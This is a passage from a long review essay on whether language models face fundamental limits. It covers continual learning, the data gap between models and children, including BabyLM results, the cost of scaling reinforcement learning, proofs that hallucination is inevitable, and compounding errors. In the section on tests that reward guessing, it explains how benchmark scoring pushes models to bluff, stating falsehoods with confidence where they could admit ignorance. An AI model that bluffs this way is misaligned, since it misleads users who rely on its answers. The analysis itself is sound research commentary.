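Current models also learn by reinforcement, which can reward strategies that no person ever demonstrated, so the narrow claim doesn't apply during that training. When training stops, the weights freeze again and the wider claim applies. More promisingly, rewards on very long tasks might teach habits that work with fixed weights, such as writing down a lesson and looking for it when a similar problem comes up. The sceptics think notes can't replace understanding. Their opponents reply that models already do programming tasks that take people a day, and that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule this out. The sceptics answer that somebody who had read billions of lines of code wouldn't need to learn anything new to do that work. Both explanations fit the models' success, so experiments on material missing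 from training are important for deciding between them.

Developers also retrain their models. Each new version can learn from the last one's mistakes, so a series of models learns from experience even if no single model does. This answers the objection that language models can't keep up with the world, but it is less help to a customer who explained something on Monday and needs the model to know it on Tuesday. It also doesn't refute the narrow claim, because the learning happens when developers change the weights. Imitation may at least make that learning faster. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), GPT-2-type models that had first trained on language were quicker to learn mathematical concepts, such as zero, that were missing from their earlier arithmetic training.

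Some systems continue to train while in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google system with a memory component that adjusts its own weights as the model reads. Ordinary training prepares this component to learn well. The largest version had only 760 million parameters, but if the design worked at scale, next-word prediction would have helped produce a system that learns continually, though the system would still need to change its weights during use. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, also suspects that the sharp boundary between context and weights may have to go, since connections in the brain change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime.

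Another reply is that fixed weights prevent a model only from acquiring new abilities, not from having them. If somebody built a machine that learned continually and became a fine mathematician after a year, they could save its weights and run frozen copies that were just as good at mathematics. This matters for Philosophy Bear's question because most self-contained written tasks call for abilities that a model could have acquired beforehand. The exceptions are tasks whose text teaches something truly new. Lampinen adds that slow learners may still reach new insights in mathematics, and a later section describes such discoveries.

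### Patel on practising every skill

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) looks for evidence in what AI companies spend money on. They now build practice environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, this "pre-baking" is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to earlier expert systems. Specialists helped to program their reasoning into those systems by hand, whereas companies now pay specialists to write examples.

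Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks this answer missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and next week she will have another small task that nobody else has. She learns these tasks on the job, so her employer doesn't have to set up a training programme for each one.

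One counterargument Patel considers is that the exercises are a means of building an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make machines learn. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. But people can build systems that outperform them, as programmers did with chess, and a researcher that can run experiments doesn't need the ability it is trying to create. His other answer is better. Automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so companies that pay for such training seem to expect models to keep learning poorly by themselves.

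The second counterargument is that teaching a model a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of it learn the skill separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

Patel is right about jobs, but his dilemma leaves out timing. A company that expects a human-like learner in three years can still make money from exercises that pay off in six months, so its spending shows little more than that it isn't counting on such a learner right away. Patel himself expected gradual progress. He thought companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level would take another 5 to 10 years.

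### What would prove the sceptics wrong?

If the sceptics' argument succeeds, it shows that the method is a barrier for models whose weights stay fixed in use. It can't show that models that write out intermediate steps are unable in principle to learn as people do. The sceptics grant that such a model, with unlimited room to write, could carry out any computation one step at a time, including a simulation of another learner, but they think this would take an absurd amount of computation.

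A fairly inexpensive experiment could refute the narrow claim. Laskin and colleagues trained their student on histories that ran until the teachers had finished improving, so it could simply have copied the finished strategy. Researchers could instead stop every history while the teachers were still mediocre, train a network on those histories, freeze its weights and let it play. If it matched the teachers' later performance, it would have learned how to improve rather than just how to act as they did. The tasks would have to be rich enough that no simple rule, like returning to where it last found a reward, could explain the result.

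For language, the way to test the claim about concepts is to run the linear algebra experiment on a strong reasoning model with fixed weights, giving it textbooks and unlimited notes. The claim would be false if the model solved problems that required several layers of new concepts and did better after weeks of study than after an hour. If it failed but larger models failed steadily less, the barrier would be one of degree or cost.

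## Does needing far more text than a child point to a deeper fault?

A system that kept learning after deployment and forgot nothing could still be a poor colleague if it needed thousands of times more practice than a person to learn each new skill. Pre-training gives some reason to expect this, because children become fluent on a tiny fraction of the text a language model trains on.

### How large is the gap?

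DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives a figure of 33 trillion for the larger model, V4-Pro. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words.

A five-year-old has heard about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), so V4-Pro had 500,000 times as much. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million words for a 13-year-old, which makes the ratio between 125,000 and 500,000. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million words for people of college age, which still leaves a ratio of more than 70,000.

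These figures are rough, partly because models split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, puts its training text at 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion if split the way other models do it. Estimates for children vary even more. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year, whereas the psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, allows for up to a million a month, or 12 million a year.

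A bigger problem is that V4-Pro's training text includes scientific papers and many languages, which no child has to learn. A fair ratio would compare how much text a model and a child each need to reach the same ability.

Children also get more than words. They handle the things people are talking about, and people answer them. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* adds that critics of the comparison credit children with innate biases, such as a tendency to look for hierarchical structure. Evolution may therefore have given children some of what models have to learn from text. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't contain the equivalent of 25 trillion words. It could supply a brain that learns well from little data, in which case the gap comes from a difference in how children and models learn.

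### Children speed up

Frank offers a clue to what the difference might be. He modelled the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, using checklists their parents filled in several times. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, kappa. If kappa is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Average kappa ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo.

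Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' kappa was about 1. Each doubling of the text removed the same share of the remaining error, as scaling laws predict, and they did not get better at learning as they saw more text.

The children's acceleration probably comes partly from maturation, since their memory and processing speed improve over those years. They may also use the words they know to work out new ones. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a word from its context, so Frank's small models don't show that the design rules out acceleration. But it does seem to come late in training. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite evidence that the attention units needed for in-context learning develop only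 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has encountered.

### What models learn from a child's share of text

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on about as much language as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which has English tracks for 100 million and 10 million words. The rules on the BabyLM site allow a model to go through its training text at most ten times.

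The English tracks use nine measures. BLiMP tests grammar by comparing the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences. Other tests cover skills such as tracking an object as it moves between boxes. Two measures compare models with people. One checks whether words the model rates as unlikely also slow human readers, and the other checks whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

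*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best overall score in the 10-million-word track was 42.25 on 8 September 2026. The overall score averages nine very different scales, so the separate results are more informative. Across the ten entries it compares, scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from 67 to 73, while guessing would score 50. Scores on everyday physical reasoning ranged from 36 to 41, while guessing would score 37.5. These models had learned a fair amount of grammar and almost no physical common sense. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75 by early May.

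Earlier entries did better on grammar. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored 81 when trained on 10 million words and 86 when trained on 100 million, while people score about 90. The 2024 rules didn't limit how many times a model could read the same text, which probably helped. If errors kept falling by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in text, GPT-BERT would reach 90 at a little over a billion words, or about 25 times what a five-year-old has heard. This estimate rests on only two scores, but it suggests that the gap for basic grammar is much closer to 25-fold than to 500,000-fold.

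Some failures persist despite the overall trend. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models barely beat chance on how English forms questions, whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Children can ask and answer simple questions by the age of two, according to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*.

### Which changes helped

Changes to what the model has to predict, or to its design, have helped most. GPT-BERT practises predicting the next word and also filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The organisers of the 2025 round trained it and GPT-2 on the same text, with these average scores on the language tasks:

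| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mix of the two exercises | 57.3 | 62.7 |

GPT-BERT with 10 million words beat GPT-2 with 100 million, so the better method more than made up for having a tenth of the text. The organisers put little effort into tuning GPT-2, which explains some of the difference. But comparisons with ordinary models outside the competition show the same effect on a larger scale. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-410m, a standard next-token predictor, scored 80.5 on BLiMP after about 300 billion tokens. GPT-BERT did as well in 2024 on 10 million words, about 23,000 times less text, although it trained on that text repeatedly and a larger model had written a third of it.

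In the 2025 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks trained its model by hiding the words the model found hardest to predict. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat GPT-BERT. The most popular idea was to present text in a planned order, such as simple to complex, but this brought no consistent benefit when people chose the order. Speech addressed to children didn't reliably help either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of it got the same BLiMP score as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

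The leading 2026 entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that carried out the research itself. The system hid more of the nearby words, so the model had to rely on words further back, and it kept the model's predictions on ordinary text from drifting. This raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25. Models trained on about as much text as a child encounters have improved, but recent gains have been small.

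### The case that continual learning wouldn't be enough

Some sceptics think this inefficiency matters more than the lack of continual learning. They often cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game *StarCraft II*. By their count, it played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games after first learning from recordings of human games. They very generously assume that a professional has played for 23 years, and AlphaStar still needed over 2,500 times as much play.

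If a new laboratory assistant needs 20 slides to learn how her employer prepares samples, a machine that learned at AlphaStar's rate would need 50,000. The laboratory may not produce that many before it changes the procedure, and perfect memory wouldn't make up for the missing slides. For some skills, such as psychotherapy, hardly any data exist because privacy keeps most sessions from being recorded.

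However, AlphaStar is a poor stand-in for a language model. It was trained only on *StarCraft*, whereas a language model learning to read slides would already have learned what a cell is. The example shows how slow reinforcement learning can be for a narrow system, but not how many examples a system trained on broad text would need.

The sceptics add that nobody can afford to make up for slow learning with more computing. They rely on *How Well Does RL Scale?*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord worked out in October 2025 what it would cost to keep scaling up reinforcement learning. He began with a chart of how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics exam. Using 100 times more computing when the model was answering questions raised its score from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that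 rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more computing (100 squared).

He then converted this into generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training, and earlier estimates equated such a step with about 1,000 times more computing when the model is used. Squaring the 1,000 gives a million times more reinforcement learning for one more step.

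Ord thinks companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning a million-fold by then without doubling the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. But xAI indicated that its Grok 4 model had used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost hundreds of thousands of times. To illustrate, Ord imagines replacing each of Grok 4's 200,000 chips with five data centres as big as the one that housed them all, and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

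The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives sparse feedback as one reason for the poor returns from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it may write a million tokens and then receive only a pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information.

Ord's figure depends on several assumptions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, so he had to infer the scale. He assumes that slopes from mathematics exams hold for other abilities and far beyond the range of the data, and that neither chips nor training methods improve. Later charts for o3 and GPT-5 fitted his slope, but they also came from OpenAI.

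Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls this evidence thin and cites a smaller-scale experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's estimate from a million to a thousand. The estimate is a good argument against repeating the 2025 recipe with more chips. But it is about raising a model's general ability, so we can't use it to work out how much practice a model needs to learn one new skill.

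### Does slow learning matter?

One reply is that a model has to learn a skill only once, and then every copy has it. If a person needs 1,000 hours of practice and a model needs 2.5 million, a thousand copies working around the clock could get that much practice in 104 days. Millions of customers could then use the result, so the cost per customer might be tiny. But this helps little with knowledge specific to one employer, which Patel thinks most jobs depend on.

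In-context learning is the better answer for laboratory tasks. On this view, pre-training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so the fair comparison is between a trained model and an adult who both face something new. Chinchilla needed only two example sentences to handle nested clauses that earlier models had failed on, so it can't be thousands of times slower than a person at learning that task. But models are much less reliable when the context contains truly new concepts, as the previous section described, and those are the cases the sceptics care about.

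Optimists also point out that efficiency keeps improving. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a model at a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to ten-fold a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's models needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. These gains are impressive, but they are in the resources needed to use an ability that a model has already learned. Some of the drop in cost comes from cheaper chips, and some from small models trained to imitate the output of large ones. The gains don't show that the amount of experience needed to learn something new is falling as fast. The BabyLM scores come closer to measuring that, and they have improved much more slowly.

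### Gwern's proposal

The essayist Gwern suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that developers may be training networks in the wrong way. Gwern rates this speculative proposal "unlikely" to be right but gives it the highest score for importance.

Current models read an enormous amount of text and change their weights a little at a time. They remember a great deal but can fail on a slightly altered problem, whereas people forget most of what they read but often grasp the general idea. Gwern attributes this difference to brains having far more connections than they need to fit their experience, and to their learning in large steps. Gwern proposes training a hugely oversized network on a small, carefully chosen and very varied set of text, with large changes to its weights at each step. These changes should push the network out of solutions that depend on memorised detail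 until it reaches one that generalises, a process Gwern calls catapulting.

The idea draws on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. A catapulted model would also perform badly until near the end of training. Developers tend to abandon runs that look like failures, which might explain why nobody has come across one.

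It would also contradict the Chinchilla scaling law. Under that law, even an infinitely large model that read 130 million tokens once would have a loss of about 3.9, twice Chinchilla's. Gwern suggests training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, then testing them on arithmetic and small images, including examples designed to cause errors. For now, the proposal is not evidence that such a method exists.

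### Cost or method?

For most self-contained written tasks, needing far more text than a child has only made models more expensive to train, and developers have paid for it. A model can write good English even if it needed 25 trillion words to learn how. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models can't reach human-level language, except in languages and subjects where enough text doesn't exist.

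The gap between how much text models and people need to learn looks more like a barrier of method. Developers can't close it by adding text, since the goal is to use less, and under the usual training a bigger model only partly makes up for having less text. In BabyLM, changing the training exercise helped more than using ten times as much text. The main reason to doubt that the barrier is one of method is in-context learning, which came from scaling up ordinary pre-training and made models much quicker to pick up some new tasks.

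An experiment could show whether the barrier is one of degree, cost or method. Researchers would invent a skill that appears in no training text, such as a system of notation with its own rules, and count how many examples people need to master it. They would then do the same for several models that differ only in scale, letting them learn from context or by changing their weights. If the number falls steadily towards the human figure as models grow, the barrier is one of degree or cost, depending on how expensive the larger models are. If it levels off at hundreds or thousands of times the human figure, and a different training method at the same scale brings it down, the barrier is one of method.

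## Do mathematical proofs show that models must always make errors?

Some researchers think mathematics rules out a fully reliable language model, no matter how much text it learns from or how it learns. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that every model, however large, must hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact). Some of the proofs are sound and one is easy to repair, but they imply much less about real chatbots than the researchers conclude.

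### A truth built to defeat every model

The main proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, had already applied it to language models. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions. Here three models answer three yes-or-no questions:

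| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Each answer in the bottom row is the opposite of the diagonal answer above it. Model A answers yes to question 1, so the truth is no. Model B answers yes to question 2, so the truth is also no. Model C answers no to question 3, so the truth is yes. Every model therefore has at least one wrong answer. The same rule works for an infinite list with a separate row for each model at each stage of its training, as long as a computer could generate the list.

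Mohsin and colleagues conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". But the proof sets the right answers only after listing the models, and it sets them so that every model gets at least one wrong. If Model A is tested on "Is gold a metal?" and says yes, the proof sets the right answer to no. This shows that for any such list, there is some possible set of right answers on which every model fails. It doesn't follow that the models fail on the answers that are actually right. Xu and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that a model which answers unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world".

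There is also a program that gets every question in the table right, because a computer can carry out the rule behind the bottom row, but that program isn't on the list. So the proof shows that no such list contains a perfect program for every possible truth, while a chatbot has to match only one.

Xu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply to models with outside tools, since a tool can supply information about the truth that the training examples don't contain. This is right for a database that holds the answers, but a model with a calculator is still a computer program and could go on the list like any other. So could a person, if a computer could in principle simulate her. With a fourth row for her and a fourth question, we could choose the correct answers so that she gets one wrong too.

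### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

One wrong answer among infinitely many hardly matters, so Mohsin and colleagues also try to prove that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but the proof they give doesn't work. With models and questions numbered from 0, they reverse the answer that model number k mod (k+1) gives to question k, where k mod (k+1) is the remainder after dividing k by k+1. Since k is smaller than k+1, that remainder is always k. Question 7 is therefore used only against model 7, and the proof guarantees only one error per model, as before.

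The repair is to use a schedule that keeps returning to every model. Cantor's pairing formula provides one:

k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j

The Cantor pairing function gives every pair of whole numbers i and j its own number k and leaves no k unused. Suppose the correct answer to question k is defined as the opposite of model i's answer. The models then come up in the order 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 and so on. Model 0 is wrong on questions 0, 2, 5, 9 and infinitely many more, because j can be any whole number, and the same holds for every other model. The theorem is therefore true, although the proof is faulty.

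Xu and colleagues have a valid proof of their own for questions with unlimited possible answers. They define the correct answer to question k as one that none of the models from 0 to k gives. Model 10 is then wrong about question 10 and every later question, so it gets at most ten questions right. No working chatbot has a record like that, so the correct answers defined in the proof have little to do with the real ones.

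Even infinitely many errors may have almost no practical effect. Suppose users ask one question half the time, a second a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about everything after the twentieth question makes infinitely many errors, but a user gets a wrong answer only about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to answer the diagonal proofs. It proves that, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask, enough accurate training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as you like.

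Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a very crude learner, which memorises the answers to all the questions it has seen and returns a blank for any other. It would need an absurd amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form more than 10^28 strings of up to 20 characters. They use it only to show that when a real model makes a mistake, the cause is its data or its algorithm and not the diagonal argument, and they succeed. They haven't shown that errors can be made rare with a feasible amount of data and computation, so a lack of resources could still be a barrier.

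### Questions that no program can settle

The halting problem makes a better argument, because its correct answers aren't chosen to make the models wrong. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If somebody claimed to have such a predictor, you could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what the predictor says it will do.

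Mohsin and colleagues infer that a model which always answers either "halts" or "runs forever" must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only 12, the model combined with a table of the 12 correct answers would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The proof is sound, and it establishes a barrier in principle for any computer that must give one of those two answers.

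A computer can avoid false statements about whether programs halt if it may also answer "I don't know". A cautious system could run each program for an hour, report that it halts if it finishes in that time, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. It would leave many questions open but never state a falsehood. As Mohsin and colleagues object, a refusal reveals incompleteness, but incompleteness is not hallucination, and people's knowledge is incomplete in the same way. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture will halt only if the conjecture is false, so mathematicians can't say whether the program halts until somebody settles the conjecture.

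They also point out that users really do ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. But Turing's theorem is about a method that works for every program, and it doesn't make each individual loop hard. A loop that counts from one to ten stops, and a programmer or a model can see that it does. (Problems that are solvable but need a lot of computation are a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

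### Facts that follow from nothing else

Mohsin and colleagues' third argument concerns facts without any pattern, such as the birthdays of strangers. They state that to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε, and with confidence 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to

(m/ε²) × log(m/δ)

The proof uses a standard result about how many examples are enough as if it showed how many are necessary. The result doesn't rule out that fewer examples would also be enough.

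A simple case shows that the formula can't give the minimum number of examples needed. Suppose there are a million facts and each training example correctly states one of them, picked at random. After 18.4 million examples, there is at least a 99% chance that every fact has come up, in which case a learner that memorises what it sees will make no errors. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 184 billion examples (before any constant factor), and this number grows without limit as the permitted error approaches zero. The 1/ε² factor applies to harder problems, in which the examples themselves can be wrong.

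It remains true that nobody can work out an arbitrary fact from other facts, so a learner has to come across it somewhere. This applies to people as well as models, which is why both look things up.

### Why prediction produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful theory, because it predicts which falsehoods a model will produce and roughly how many. The theory relates writing true statements to the simpler task of distinguishing true statements from false ones.

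Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random but plausible falsehoods. Use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgements − V/F − d

V is the number of valid statements and F is the number of plausible falsehoods. V/F is small for birthdays, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, d, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

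The formula holds because both ways of misjudging a statement lead to false output. If a falsehood is above the cut-off, the model gives it a noticeable probability and will sometimes write it. If true statements are below the cut-off, the training text contains statements from that region, so a well-calibrated model has to produce statements from there about as often, and nearly all the statements there are false. So a model that misjudges 10% of the pile will produce falsehoods nearly 20% of the time. Pre-training keeps d small, because if the two shares differed, a simple adjustment could still improve the model's predictions.

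For facts without a pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contained an earlier version of this result, which builds on Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are of species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it.

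The theory fits the pattern of models' errors. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in so many places. According to Mohsin and colleagues, GPT-4's factual precision was above 90% for very popular people but below 40% for people whose Wikipedia pages get very few views. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

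Other errors come from the model's design. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A model that uses only the previous two words, as many did in the 1980s, can't distinguish the two sentences and must be wrong at least half the time. This is a barrier in principle for such models, but not for models that use more of the preceding text. More recently, DeepSeek-V3, which processes tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out and gets the right answer.

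A finished system can still avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have had only pre-training. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. It would predict ordinary text very badly, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to answer questions. So when a model hallucinates about facts it hasn't learned, the barrier comes from the method used to build it.

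### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, and it does reduce some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers measure success keeps it from doing more. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance on the other 40 and about 64 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 36 false statements. A developer who wants to top the leaderboard will prefer the model that guesses, just as a student will answer every question on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

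Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then positive only when the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper's figure of two is a slip). The guesser's score falls to 64 − 108, or −44, while the cautious model still scores 60.

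This explains why developers might train models to bluff, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new rules to see how much would change. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

The birthday and dissertation tests used models from May 2025, and GPT-4 is even older, so these results don't show how often the models of late 2026 hallucinate or decline to answer. Measuring that requires the shares of questions each model gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer, because an accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals.

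### When the question leaves the answer open

Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a "reliability ceiling" for each task:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. Suppose a company has eight standard replies to customers and uses them equally often, so that choosing among them takes three bits. A customer's email narrows the choice to two equally likely replies, which leaves one bit. The email has removed two of the three bits, so the ceiling is two thirds. This is a share of information rather than an accuracy rate, and the best anyone could do from the email alone is to pick the right reply half the time.

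Majumdar divides what the prompt leaves open into a resolvable part and a subjective part. If the choice depends on whether the customer has paid, the payment record settles it and the ceiling rises to 1, but no record can settle a matter of taste. He therefore sorts tasks into three groups. In arithmetic and formal proofs, the prompt fully determines the answer. In factual questions and medical diagnosis, extra information could determine it. In creative writing, he thinks no information could determine it.

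The ceiling follows from a basic theorem of information theory, that processing a message can't add information about something the message doesn't reveal. It is a barrier in principle, but it applies equally to a person who reads the same email. The ceiling also depends on what counts as a right answer. Majumdar allows that many programs can meet one specification, and says the ceiling for code is 1 if any program that passes the tests counts as right. Similarly, no poet could reproduce the exact poem another poet would have written on a subject, but a reader who asks for a poem wants a good one, and many different poems could meet that request.

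He also compares the best scores on existing benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the top models' scores have converged, the best score is nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top scores have converged well below the maximum. He would expect this if writing had a lower ceiling, but he acknowledges that the ceiling can't be observed directly. Judges who rarely give full marks for a story would produce the same pattern.

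### Do small errors add up?

The best-known argument for inevitable failure needs only one line of algebra. Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a Harvard talk that language models are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

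If e is 0.01 and n is 100, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, it falls to about one in 23,000. LeCun called the problem unfixable "without a major redesign", and he was still calling such models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that it assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The last assumption matters most. A model working through a problem can write down a wrong result, detect that it doesn't fit, and correct it. Under LeCun's formula, the chance that the model will reach a wrong answer can only rise, but *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*,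 a reply on the forum LessWrong, observes that it falls again when the model corrects itself.

Miranda suggests comparing the formula with one that allows recovery. Suppose a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and one that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track. The share of time it spends on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. After 100 tokens its chance of being on track is 91%, compared with 37% without recovery, and after 10,000 tokens it is still 91%. The 10% is illustrative, and real recovery rates will depend on the task, but any steady chance of recovery keeps the probability of being on track from approaching zero.

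Repeating each step and taking a vote can also catch errors. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and the first answer to get three votes wins, a wrong answer will win only about once in 100,000 steps, provided the errors are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER used voting to solve a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. Without correction, even a 50% chance of a perfect run would have required an error rate below one in a million.

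Voting works best on tasks with short, separate steps, and it can't fix every mistake. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes between slips that vary across attempts and gaps in knowledge, which are similar every time. If a model has learned the wrong birthday for someone, all its votes may go to the same wrong date.

Majumdar's own analysis of long answers assumes that later words never undo an earlier mistake, which is LeCun's most doubtful assumption. He then shows that a checker that repairs mistakes along the way slows the decline. He argues that this suits code better than poetry, because a missing bracket shows up nearby, whereas a rhyme scheme depends on lines the model hasn't written yet. That is plausible, but for code he proves only that the extra damage from earlier mistakes grows at most exponentially with length, which he says is true of every task. His theorem therefore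 doesn't establish that errors build up more slowly in code.

### Do any of these limits separate models from people?

The barriers that hold in principle are not specific to language models. Missing information limits anyone who has to answer from the same prompt. The diagonal argument and the halting problem apply to anything that a computer could simulate. Someone who believes that no computer could simulate a human mind can argue that people are exempt from both, but would still need evidence that people can answer the questions that machines can't. Nobody has a method for predicting whether an arbitrary program will halt.

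Models and people may still differ in how often they state falsehoods and how well they recognise what they don't know, but the proofs don't settle this, so it has to be measured. People also bluff in exams, but outside school, as Kalai and colleagues note, they learn the value of admitting uncertainty. Models may already have part of what they need to learn this too. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's answers and its internal activity both gave some indication whether it was right.

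## Is there a limit to what a model can work out before each word?

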